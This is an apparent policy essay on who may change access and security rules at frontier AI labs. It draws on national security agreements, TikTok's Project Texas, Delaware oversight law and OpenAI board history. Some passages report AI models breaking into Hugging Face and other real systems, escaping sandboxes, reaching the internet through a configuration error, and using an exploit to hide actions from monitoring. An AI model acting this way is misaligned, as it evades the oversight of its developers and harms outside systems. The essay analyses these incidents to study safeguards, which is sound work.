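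Every arrangement except the board resolution requires a government security committee, which is a permanent committee of the board. Its members are the government-approved outsiders and any directors who are also cleared officers. New outsiders must have no previous involvement with the company or its foreign owner. The committee makes sure the company investigates and reports violations, and management needs the chair's agreement to appoint or replace the security officer.

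The company also needs a government-approved technology control plan. The plan prescribes badges, escorts, separate work areas and other measures to keep foreign staff and visitors away from information they aren't authorized to see. Another plan shows which computer networks the company shares with its foreign owner and which it keeps apart.

### An access rule the board can't repeal

BETA Technologies' *Security Control Agreement* (2025) shows how a national security agreement can stop a company's leaders from rewriting its security policies. BETA makes electric aircraft in Vermont and does work for the Defense Department. Its foreign shareholder, a company controlled by Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, owned less than 4% of its shares at signing.

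BETA's board had to pass a resolution excluding the shareholder's people from classified and export-controlled information. The board may not repeal or amend that resolution "without prior approval of DCSA". This graded amendment rule is part of the company's own governance and directly protects an access restriction. By contrast, OpenAI's memorandum with California protects the nonprofit's control of the company but has no terms on who may run a model.

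The agreement also protects the people who enforce the rule:

- Outside directors must act in the US national interest first, and in the interests of BETA and its shareholders where the two don't conflict.
- Shareholders can't normally remove an outside director until DCSA states in writing that it doesn't object and has approved a successor.
- BETA can't remove its security officer without the consent of the security committee's chair.
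- Committee members and the security officer must make their best efforts to ensure that DCSA learns of any known violation, or attempted violation.

The second of these terms could have helped the company in the $8.5 million case, but it has a gap. BETA may remove an outside director immediately if someone deems this necessary to prevent "actual or possible damage to the Company", as long as it notifies DCSA by the time of the removal. A determined chief executive could probably cite some possible damage to justify a removal.

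The restriction is also narrower than it first appears. The resolution that BETA can't amend alone concerns the Qatari shareholder, so an American executive who wanted fewer logs of his own activity would not need to change it. BETA must report any changes to its security procedures, and the reasons for them, once a year, but it can apparently make some of those changes before reporting them.

The government, however, keeps most of the power to change the agreement. It can add any safeguard it considers necessary to keep the shareholder out, and its interpretation of the agreement is final. Only DCSA can terminate it. If BETA commits a material breach, the government can revoke its clearance and cancel its classified contracts, which would probably hurt a defence contractor far more than a fine.

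### Project Texas

TikTok tried to go much further with Project Texas, a plan to separate its American operations from ByteDance, its Chinese parent, without changing who owned them. The plan was a response to a CFIUS investigation of an acquisition by ByteDance. CFIUS worried that China could obtain Americans' data or influence what they watched. *Project Texas* (Perault and Sacks, 2023) is the fullest early account of the plan. It is based on a briefing by TikTok executives, and TikTok had funded the research centre that Perault directed.

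TikTok moved the employees who handled American data into a new subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security (USDS). TikTok would nominate the subsidiary's independent directors, CFIUS would review them, and they would report to CFIUS instead of ByteDance. The government could reject anyone USDS wanted to hire.

Oracle would host TikTok's American service and monitor the data going in and out. Oracle and an inspector approved by CFIUS would examine TikTok's code, and the software could run only if Oracle digitally signed it. If Oracle found signs of a critical security threat, it would have a day to tell CFIUS. A lab under a similar arrangement couldn't run a version of its access software that skipped logging unless the outside company signed it.

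Four other outside monitors and auditors would check different parts of the system. TikTok put the cost at $1.5 billion to set up USDS and $700 million to $1 billion a year to run it.

A draft agreement from the summer of 2022 would have given the government even more power. Firstpost, citing Forbes, reported that agencies could have inspected TikTok's records and servers with little or no notice and blocked executive appointments at the data security unit. Gizmodo reported that in extreme cases they could have demanded that TikTok temporarily shut down in the United States. Ama Adams, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray (2023), considered the inspections and the third-party monitor fairly typical, but had never seen language go so far in setting up a structure with "allegiance to the United States".

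### Why the government said no

The government never signed the proposed security agreement with TikTok. Congress instead passed a law in 2024 banning TikTok unless ByteDance sold the app's American business, and the D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, upheld it that December. According to the court's summary, quoted in legal scholar Eric Goldman's *DC Circuit Says the TikTok Ban Is Censorship, But Upholds It Anyway*, officials doubted that they had "sufficient visibility and resources" to monitor TikTok's promises and didn't trust ByteDance to comply in good faith.

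They had some reason for distrust. In December 2022 ByteDance admitted that employees had obtained two journalists' data while looking for the source of leaks. In January 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported, based on interviews and internal documents, that TikTok managers sometimes told staff to share American users' data with ByteDance colleagues outside the official channels. Access controls run by Oracle are much less useful if a manager can ask a subordinate to bypass them.

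The design might still work. TikTok was carrying out the plan without a signed agreement, so nobody had tested it with CFIUS inspecting the company and penalising breaches. The government also feared pressure from Beijing, which wouldn't be the main worry with an American founder. But the doubt about monitoring applies to AI labs too. If federal officials didn't expect to keep track of one app's software even with Oracle's help, they would struggle with a research system whose code changes every day.

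### The joint venture that replaced it

In January 2026 a joint venture took over data protection, content moderation and the security of the recommendation algorithm for TikTok's American users. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each hold 15%, and ByteDance kept 19.9%. Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors were to hold another 30.1%, according to a memo described by Fortune (2025). According to Fortune (2026), the key difference from Project Texas is ownership.

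Much of the rest resembles Project Texas. Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements* describes a venture built on the USDS organisation. Oracle stores American data in its cloud and helps to review the code. Will Farrell, the chief security officer, was one of the two people chosen to lead USDS under Project Texas. An independent director chairs the board's security committee, and outside experts audit the security programme.

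Under Project Texas, Oracle would have been a contractor that reported problems to CFIUS, but it now owns part of the business it checks, and one of its executives sits on the board. Silver Lake's announcement doesn't mention a government-approved director or a requirement for official consent before the venture changes its access rules, though unpublished documents may include such terms.

The US government ultimately trusted a change of owner more than controls on the old one. If an AI lab's founder were the danger, the equivalent would be to make the founder give up control of the company, a far bigger step than requiring them to keep logs.

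### Why the agreements miss American founders

Outsiders may not know whether a frontier AI lab has signed terms like these, because CFIUS usually keeps the names of companies confidential. BETA's agreement is public because the company filed it before listing its shares. Foreign investors in frontier labs include the Qatari fund behind BETA's shareholder, which has invested in Anthropic, and MGX, which has invested in OpenAI. But a small stake without a board seat or special access to technology normally falls outside CFIUS's authority. The rules for contractors apply only if a lab needs access to classified information.

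Even a lab that had signed a national security agreement would have promised to keep foreigners out, not to restrain its own chief executive. The contractor rules can restrain him somewhat. Under BETA's agreement, DCSA may require company officers to get a security clearance or accept exclusion from classified information, so an American executive can lose access to that information at the company he runs. But an unreleased model isn't normally classified, so he could keep using it.

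The government could fairly easily adapt the agreement to cover everyone at the lab, including its officers, instead of the Qatari shareholder, and to require logs and a second approval instead of exclusion. Making the lab sign would be harder. BETA wanted defence work and TikTok wanted to stay in the country, but a lab with American owners and no classified contracts needs neither kind of permission. The government could make these terms a condition of buying the lab's models, or Congress could require them by law. Either approach would also give officials power over the people who run the lab's security, which would create other dangers.

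### The exemption under two agreements

Suppose a lab has signed an agreement like BETA's, and its American chief executive orders unlogged access to an unreleased model for himself and two American colleagues. The order leaves the exclusion of foreigners in place, so he doesn't need DCSA's consent. If the change affects the lab's procedures for protecting classified or export-controlled information, the government may read about it in the next annual report. The order violates the agreement only if there is a further problem, such as a colleague who represents the foreign shareholder and gets access to protected information through the model.

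Under the adapted agreement, the chief executive needs the government's consent before anyone turns off a log. If he is protecting a confidential acquisition, he could ask that the outside directors, who are used to keeping secrets, read his logs in place of the security staff. If he wants to turn off a log only to save time, he has to persuade people whose first duty isn't to the company's schedule.

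If the leader gives the order anyway, the head of security can refuse and must report the attempt. He can't remove her for refusing unless the committee's chair agrees. A leader planning a coup would therefore bypass her and go straight to an administrator, much as TikTok's managers reportedly went around the official channels. He might also dismiss the outside directors on the grounds that they were damaging the company. The government would have to be told of their dismissal by the time it took effect, but it might not learn about the three accounts until a monitor's next visit.

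## The case for leaving leaders free to change security rules

People who would leave AI leaders free to change their own security rules argue first that a company under attack may have very little time to get an outsider's consent. The leaders hear of an attack first, employ the engineers who understand it, and take much of the blame if the defence fails. A regulator or a government-approved director knows less and has less reason to hurry.

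Few people at the labs now defend complete freedom. OpenAI's Chris Lehane asked Congress in September 2026 for mandatory rules "that can evolve as the technology does", according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) put acting soon ahead of perfecting the policy. Anthropic has moved the same way. Its *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) warned against rigid government standards because methods of testing models go out of date within months. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, said policymaking "was built for a slower world". But the framework Anthropic (2026) published that month would require independent evaluators to check labs' assessments of their own risks. It would also require each lab to maintain a security programme and give a government agency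 the details on request. The lab would still design the programme, and the framework doesn't require official approval of changes to it.

The view worth testing is that the law may require a lab to be secure, but its leaders should decide from week to week what security requires.

### How a good rule goes bad

Security advice can go out of date. For years, many organisations made their staff change passwords every few months. In 2017 the US standards agency NIST advised against the practice, because people responded by choosing weaker passwords that followed a pattern. A lab that needed a regulator's consent to remove any control would have had to keep this harmful rule until the regulator agreed.

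The people who write rules for frontier AI have much less experience to draw on. Anthropic gave this as one reason for rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The original policy, from 2023, tied stricter safeguards to particular levels of capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. When its models approached those levels, the company often couldn't tell whether they had crossed them. The models passed quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the results come in.

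A strict rule can also discourage honesty. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* summarises Anthropic's complaint that it had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher capability level, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Access rules could create a similar incentive, since a lab that can't easily remove a control may decide never to add it.

Fixed rules can also lead to box-ticking. An engineer who has to approve 60 access requests a day will probably stop reading them, but the lab's records will still show that every request was approved. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case in which automated monitors flagged some of the tasks used to train the company's models. Human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't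 blame box-ticking for this, but these reviews would have satisfied a rule that only required a review to take place.

A fixed rule can also lock in a weak defence. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research reported an exploit that agents inside OpenAI could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards. If its approved security plan had specified the faulty monitor by name, engineers might have spent the first day debating whether a replacement counted as an improvement.

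These arguments are persuasive that rules need correcting, but less so about who should correct them, which needn't be the person a rule restrains. Anthropic's trouble was with capability levels, which are hard to measure, whereas anyone with the right login can check whether an account leaves a log. Frequent revision also undermines trust, because employees can't rely much on a security rule if the next group of managers may conclude that it was a mistake. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treats the February rewrite as a matter of trust and asks how far Anthropic broke its promises. He notes that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes, wasn't at the company when it made the original commitments.

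### The summer of 2026

The best evidence for speed is how the labs responded to their own accidents. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, for the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that a larger training run stayed on hold until August 28. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as possibly the first public example of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

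In September another OpenAI model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The company stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents attack its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes (the sealed environments they ran in) and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they found and resumed training on October 1 with internet access blocked.

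Anthropic reacted similarly after discovering that its models had broken into real systems during tests. It paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks while it built software that blocks escape attempts before the model can carry them out. Anthropic had redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in a push that began in April, well before it knew of these incidents. That push also reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that contain model weights.

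A regulator that needed weeks to approve each of these steps would have made everyone less safe. But the companies lost far more time before they noticed anything. OpenAI didn't learn of the Hugging Face attack until a week after it happened (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's earliest incident, in April, went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to the company from the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat. Anthropic started reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Its leaders were free to change any security rule during those three months, but this made no difference because they didn't know anything was wrong.

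### Stopping and restarting

Every emergency measure in that list tightened security. A graded amendment rule, which requires outside consent only for changes that weaken security, would have left OpenAI and Anthropic free to take each one the same day. This is a good reply to the argument that leaders need to act quickly, and it applies to most of the examples people give.

A law that requires permission to loosen security could make it hard for a lab to resume work after a halt. OpenAI restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed its workloads individually to decide which could safely resume. Each resumption gave some model more access than it had the day before. If the law counted each one as a loosening, the company would have needed many separate permissions to return to normal work. A badly drafted rule could therefore discourage caution, because a leader who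 expects to wait weeks for permission to undo a halt may hesitate to order one.

The solution is to compare each change with the approved plan instead of with the settings it replaces. A lab that halts training for two weeks could then resume under the safeguards in its plan, or under stricter ones, without asking anyone. The draft rule for AI labs would need an extra sentence saying this, because it forbids loosening any setting that implements the plan.

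The labs already make stopping easier than restarting. When OpenAI's monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. At Anthropic, the owners of faulty training tasks had to fix them and get them certified again before another run could use them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though it expects its guidelines to change.

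The 30-minute rule also weakens the case for giving discretion to leaders in particular. The staff on duty are the ones who need to act within half an hour, and OpenAI's description does not require them to contact the chief executive. Leaders matter more in decisions to relax controls. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal expert group recommends safeguards, leaders can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A graded amendment rule would keep this sequence but give an outsider the final say on weakening a control.

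### Changes that tighten and loosen at once

Some changes don't fit neatly into either category. If hackers stole several researchers' passwords, a lab might respond by cutting access to an unreleased model from 400 researchers to five executives. This would clearly tighten security against the hackers, who would have far fewer accounts to attack, and would also make theft by an ordinary employee harder.

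But the same change removes 395 people who might have noticed an executive using the model strangely, and it creates the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider a route to a coup. The draft rule would not cover this change, because none of the five executives has gained any access or escaped any check. The lab could therefore make the change at once and describe it to the regulator as an improvement.

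The first half of such a change, restricting access, is ordinary good practice. Anthropic has reduced standing access to model weights, and OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Neither company is known to have reserved a model for its executives, but a leader who wanted to do so could describe the change in the same terms.

The table shows how a few changes look when someone judges them separately for each threat.

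| Change | Outside hackers | Ordinary employees | The lab's leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut access from 400 researchers to five executives | Tighter | Tighter | Looser, because fewer people can notice misuse |
| Move usage logs to a store that only the chief executive's office can read | Tighter, if the store is better protected | Tighter, because staff can't study the logs to avoid detection | Looser, because nobody independent reads them |
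| Replace a human second approver with software | Tighter, if it is harder to trick | Depends on who can edit the software | Looser, if the chief executive can order an edit |
| Halt all runs that can reach the internet | Tighter | Tighter | Tighter, or no change |

A lab should be free to make a change alone only if the change doesn't loosen security in any column. The last column, which covers the chief executive, is fairly easy to check. The security team lists everyone who could notice him misusing the model, once for the current rules and once for the proposed ones. If the second list is shorter, the change loosens security against him, regardless of its effect on security against hackers.

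The lab may still need to make a mixed change that night, and the law could allow it on a condition that protects against the other threat. For example, the lab could immediately restrict access to five people if one of them were someone the chief executive can't dismiss, and if the logs went to the board's safety committee. Hackers would then have only five accounts to target, and at least one person with access could object to misuse by executives without the chief executive being able to fire them.

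### Emergency access that ends by itself

A lab occasionally has to loosen a rule quickly. For example, its approval system might fail during an attack and lock engineers out of the machines they need to shut down. An early version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* included a "fast-track process" for emergencies, and any workable rule needs something similar.

Security teams call the usual solution break-glass access, after the glass over a fire alarm. An engineer opens a sealed emergency account and enters her reason. The system alerts people outside her team and gives her a digital pass that expires after, say, four hours, so nobody has to remember to cancel it. A few days later, reviewers read the record of what she did and decide whether there was a real emergency.

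Automatic expiry matters because temporary exceptions tend to stay in place. After an incident, people are tired and can easily postpone removing them. If an exception expires automatically, anyone who wants to keep the looser rule has to do extra work and make the request under their own name.

Under Anthropic's June framework, a government agency could restrict a lab before a full court case if a catastrophe seemed imminent, but the restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. The draft rule for AI labs would similarly let a lab act first, but only for 72 hours unless the regulator agreed to a longer period.

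A copy of the weights made during a three-day suspension would still work after the suspension expired, which is a good reason for the draft's ban on emergency copying. However, the draft doesn't address repeated emergencies. Ten three-day suspensions in a row would lift the rule for a month, so a second suspension within a few weeks should need outside consent from the start.

### The price of a delay

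For changes that aren't emergencies, the argument is about how long a review can take before it does more harm than good. A rough calculation with invented figures helps illustrate this.

Suppose 1% of requests to loosen a rule are abusive, each abuse would cost $10 billion, and review stops half of them. Review then saves an average of $50 million per request (0.01 × 0.5 × $10 billion). Suppose also that each day of waiting costs an honest applicant $5 million. A seven-day review then costs an average of about $35 million per request (0.99 × $5 million × 7), which is less than it saves, but a fourteen-day review costs about $69 million, which is more.

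More generally, let *p* be the share of requests that are abusive, *s* the share of abuses that review stops, *C* the cost of an abuse and *d* the daily cost of delaying an honest request. The longest delay worth accepting is

*t* = *psC* / ((1 − *p*)*d*)

which comes to about 10 days here. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Value of review per request | Longest worthwhile delay |
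|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $50 million | 10 days |
| Only 0.1% of requests are abusive | $5 million | 1 day |
| Review stops only 10% of abuses | $10 million | 2 days |
| An abuse costs $1 billion | $5 million | 1 day |
| An abuse costs $100 billion | $500 million | 101 days |
| Delay costs $50 million a day | $50 million | 1 day |
| Delay costs $500,000 a day | $50 million | 101 days |

Without assuming anything absurd, someone who believes in leaving leaders free can get a limit of one day from these numbers, and someone who worries about coups can get more than three months. Nobody has measured the share of requests that are abusive. The share of abuses that review would stop is also easy to overestimate, because the most dangerous people may never submit a request. If nine out of ten abusers bypass review undetected, it can stop at most 10% of abuses, and the limit falls to two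 days or less.

The calculation also depends on whose losses are counted. The lab pays for the delay, but most of the harm from an abuse would fall on other people. If the lab expected to bear only 1% of the $10 billion, review would be worth $500,000 per request to it, and a wait of more than about two and a half hours would cost it more than that. A chief executive acting in good faith could therefore consider a one-day review unreasonable even when the public had good reason to want a ten-day one.

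A single deadline for every request therefore makes little sense. Expensive chips sit idle while a lab waits for permission to restart a large training run, and a restart involves too many people to be a good cover for a private scheme. A regulator might have to answer the request within a day, or approve such restarts in advance.

The argument from speed is much weaker for a chief executive who wants to use an unreleased model with two colleagues, without logs or a second approver. Requests like his are rare and more suspicious, so perhaps 5% are abusive, and a day's wait might cost $50,000. With the other figures unchanged, review would be worth a delay of more than 14 years. That number isn't a serious estimate, but the assumptions would have to change enormously before the argument from speed helped him. If he needs the model for a confidential acquisition that can't wait, he and his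 colleagues can use it that afternoon with the logs on.

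## Does a board's authority reach the access permissions?

Delaware law puts a company's business under the direction of its board, so directors can overrule a chief executive on any access permission. People who rely on corporate structure conclude that the board controls access. Those who prefer custody, outside records or regulation doubt it, because directors meet a few times a year and an administrator can change a permission in a minute. The two groups mostly agree about the law but disagree about whether directors would hear of a bad change in time, and whether the staff would then obey the board or the chief executive.

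### From the instruction to the setting

The table traces the test case, in which a chief executive orders unlogged, single-approval access for himself and two colleagues. The entries assume ordinary corporate practice.

| Step | Record it leaves | Does a director hear of it? |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive tells the head of security what he wants | Perhaps a message, perhaps nothing | Only the chief executive, if he sits on the board |
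| The head of security amends the internal standard | A new version of the document | No, unless a rule tells her to notify the board |
| She sends the administrator a request | A ticket in the IT team's queue | No |
| The administrator creates the three accounts, without logs or a second approver | An entry in the identity system's own history | No; any alert goes to security staff |
| The three use the model | Computing costs, but no usage log | No |
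| The head of security reports to a board committee | Slides and minutes | Only if she mentions it or a director asks |

One director may know immediately, because chief executives usually sit on their own boards, as Altman does at OpenAI and Dario Amodei does at Anthropic. But the directors who might object rely on the report in the last row. If their committee meets every three months and the order comes on a random day, they wait about six weeks on average. A chief executive who chooses the day can make them wait nearly three months. Both figures assume that the report mentions the accounts.

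The board has one simple and powerful tool, which is to ask who can use an unreleased model without leaving a log. A head of security who had merely left an exemption from logging out of her slides would have to lie to keep it secret once asked. Many people would stay quiet for their boss but wouldn't lie to the board for him. The question only works if a director thinks to ask it and the head of security knows about the exempt accounts.

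### What the law asks directors to monitor

Delaware's courts have developed a duty for directors to monitor the company. It began with *Caremark* (1996), a case about a health care company that had paid roughly $250 million after an investigation into illegal payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to have a system that brings them information about whether the company obeys the law. He also wrote that a claim that directors failed in this duty is possibly the hardest kind to win in corporate law.

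The Delaware Supreme Court later described two ways to breach the duty. Directors can fail to set up any reporting system, or set one up and then consciously ignore its reports. In both cases a plaintiff has to show bad faith, so carelessness isn't enough.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) strengthened the first of these. Three people died in a listeria outbreak linked to the ice cream maker Blue Bell. Managers had received reports of contamination for years, but the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. The court let a shareholder's suit go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only food. The security of unreleased models is surely as important to an AI lab.

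OpenAI and Anthropic would probably pass that test easily, since both have board committees for safety. But a committee can receive a thorough report every quarter, and satisfy the law, without hearing about three accounts. A suit over hacked software at SolarWinds shows how lenient the standard is. Shareholders complained that the board had heard nothing about cybersecurity from its committees for over two years, but a Delaware judge dismissed the case in 2022. The judge found no bad faith and distinguished a poorly managed business risk from a failure to obey the law. California's SB 53 may narrow that distinction for AI labs because it makes a lab's published framework legally binding, so directors who knowingly tolerate a breach of it are also tolerating a violation of the law.

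In January 2023, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster extended the duty to monitor to officers. Shareholders of McDonald's had accused David Fairhurst, its global head of human resources, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. Laster held that officers must gather information about their own areas and report serious warning signs upward. A lab's head of security would therefore have this duty if she is an officer, and if the warning sign is an order from her boss, she would have to report it to the board. However, the court later dismissed the McDonald's suit, and a plaintiff suing a head of security would still have to show that she acted in bad faith.

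In practice, these suits all come after the harm. The claim belongs to the company, so a shareholder normally has to show why the directors can't be trusted to decide whether to bring it, and any damages go to the company. Shareholders often start by demanding internal records. Since 2025, Delaware has largely limited them to formal documents such as minutes and board materials, which wouldn't record an exemption the board never heard about. The duty gives directors a reason to build a reporting system and the head of security a reason to use it, but it doesn't ensure that anyone is told the day logging is turned off.

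### November 2023

OpenAI's board tried to use its greatest power on November 17, 2023, when four of its six directors dismissed Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The dismissal took effect immediately and extended to his access permissions. Two days later, he posted a photograph of himself at OpenAI's office with a guest badge.

Altman's removal as OpenAI's chief executive lasted five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg report. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive and started working to bring him back, so the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of Twitch. Altman then returned with a new board. Murati said in 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart otherwise.

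The directors had trouble getting reliable information long before they lacked support. Their testimony came out in spring 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Tasha McCauley, one of the four, said that the nonprofit structure depended on the company's leadership keeping the board informed, and that the directors had "real doubts" about trusting what Altman told them, according to Piedmont Exedra. Helen Toner, also one of the four, described a pattern of resistance to board oversight in a deposition quoted by Mekelburg and Poritz in *Elon Musk, Sam Altman under fire over management styles in OpenAI trial*. She also testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and the only one of the four who worked at the company, spent months gathering evidence about Altman, according to Gold and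 Delouya (2026) in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*. A board with its own source of information wouldn't have needed a fellow director to gather that evidence.

The directors who fired Altman in 2023 also had no successor whom the staff would accept and no short explanation of what he had done. "He was not consistently candid" is vague, and employees who liked Altman could easily side with him. An access dispute may be different. A board that could show employees which accounts were involved, when the change was made and which log was disabled would have a much better chance of winning their support. It would also need far less cooperation, because one administrator can restore a log, whereas the 2023 board needed hundreds of people to keep working. But directors who remember the five days before Altman's return may hesitate to confront a popular chief executive over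 an access setting.

### The safety reviews that Altman allegedly bypassed

OpenAI had an internal safety board, run jointly with Microsoft, that reviewed models before release. Former directors and employees claim that OpenAI released some models without this review. If they are right, the company's leaders have already bypassed an approval process without changing its written rules.

The best-documented case comes from 2022, when Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the safety board had approved it. Two Democratic members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, note in a letter to Altman that Microsoft first denied the test, then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. The journalist Keach Hagey reported that OpenAI's independent directors learned of the missing approval when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour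 board meeting in which nobody had mentioned it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the India test among the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal.

Murati described another case under oath, saying Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*. Musk's lawyer made a similar accusation about GPT-4 Turbo. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a board couldn't accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion rested on facts he had been asked to assume, and Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour.

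OpenAI denied Musk's claims. According to Gold and Delouya, Altman mostly responded to cross-examination by asking Musk's lawyer to point him to specific testimony or saying he wasn't aware of the accusations. OpenAI had given a fuller answer in March 2024, when it published a summary of the law firm WilmerHale's review of Altman's dismissal, which the new board had commissioned after his return. The summary said the firm had found a breakdown in trust, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal and that concerns about product safety or security had not caused the dismissal. Those findings are compatible with the former directors' complaints if the directors objected to the skipped reviews mainly because nobody had told them. The full WilmerHale report isn't public.

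The jury rejected Musk's suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The suit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so jurors could reject it whether or not they believed Murati.

Her account is one person's word against another's, but the bypass she alleges could also work on access rules. In her telling, a senior manager only had to hear that the lawyers had agreed, and nobody had to persuade the safety board or change its remit. A head of security who got the same assurance might amend the internal standard in good faith, and the administrator would have even less reason to ask questions. Requiring the lawyers' approval in writing, with a copy to a director, would make this much harder.

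### Who heard what in 2026

Months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees warned OpenAI executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing, according to an October letter from 20 House Democrats. Constantin (2026) summarises the letter, which cites the New York Times, in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time. Nothing in the letter suggests that a board member heard the warning, and OpenAI's August 31 reply to an earlier congressional letter didn't mention it.

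OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is first known to have been involved on July 21, when OpenAI (2026) announced that the committee would oversee a review. On-call staff had let the evaluation continue after the June 27 alert, more than three weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The committee may have been told something privately before July 21, but OpenAI hasn't said so.

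This delay is partly innocent. Staff who think an alert is minor won't send it to a board committee, and directors who received every alert would stop reading them. A rule could require staff to report every exemption for the chief executive, since an exemption is much easier to recognise than an ambiguous alert. But the three people in the test case would be trying to hide the exemption, whereas nobody at OpenAI seems to have been trying to hide the June alert.

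OpenAI has since improved its communication with the committee. SecurityBrief US reports that the company said it was regularly briefing the SSC on its stricter infrastructure controls and their effects. When OpenAI replayed the attack, its new monitors flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. The briefings and monitors both help with misbehaving models. The briefings could also cover exemptions for people, but the company's managers presumably decide what goes into them.

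The people most likely to tell a director have become more nervous. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. In CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, the company says they broke clear policies on sensitive information. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders and say their dismissal will make safety staff afraid to raise concerns.

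Even if OpenAI is right, an administrator who has read about the case may be unsure whom she can safely message. A director isn't an outsider, so the company could easily remove some of that doubt by adding a sentence to its policies saying that any employee may show any director any security record.

### Connecting the board to the permissions

A board could start by reserving certain access decisions for itself. British listed companies have long kept a written schedule of matters that only the board may decide, usually large acquisitions and the like. A lab's schedule could be short:

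1. Letting anyone use an unreleased model without a usage log.
2. Removing a second approver for an officer, a director or anyone on their staff.
3. Letting anyone copy an unreleased model's weights out of the company's systems.
4. Changing who can read or delete the logs.
5. Changing this list.

A committee that excludes the chief executive could make these decisions within a day if necessary. The list of decisions has to be short, or directors will approve requests without reading them. Requiring the committee's approval would remove the head of security's excuse for amending the standard on her own and give the administrator a rule to cite, but either of them could still carry out the order.

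Automatic notice covers part of that gap. The identity system would message the committee whenever someone made a change on the list, so no employee would need the courage to report it. Because an administrator might turn the messages off first, the system should send one every day, even when there are no changes, so that the committee notices if they stop. A committee with no staff may still not read the messages.

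A third option is to let only the board dismiss the head of security. Federal guidelines for large banks similarly have the board or its audit committee approve the hiring, removal and pay of the chief auditor. The protection has to cover the security head's pay and department as well, because a chief executive who can't fire her could still halve her budget or move the identity team to another manager. OpenAI's executives have rearranged who supervises the safety teams more than once. Protecting the security head would make it easier for her to refuse an order, but wouldn't help if she agreed with it or if the chief executive went straight to the administrator.

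The last option is to give the directors a delegate, someone who works for the committee and acts as second approver for every change on the list. The identity system wouldn't apply such a change until the delegate approved it. Only this option prevents the order from being carried out, provided that removing the approval requirement also needs the delegate's approval. A lab would need two or three delegates to cover nights and holidays. They would be a nuisance, and would become less independent after a few years of working alongside the people they check. Someone with the deepest administrative rights could still bypass them, although that would be much harder to explain away than following an order.

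| Measure | Effect on the order | Who could defeat it | Known at a frontier lab? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved list | Makes it a breach of company rules | Staff who obey anyway | No; Anthropic's board approves changes to its published safety policy, and OpenAI's SSC has an approval right whose terms are unpublished |
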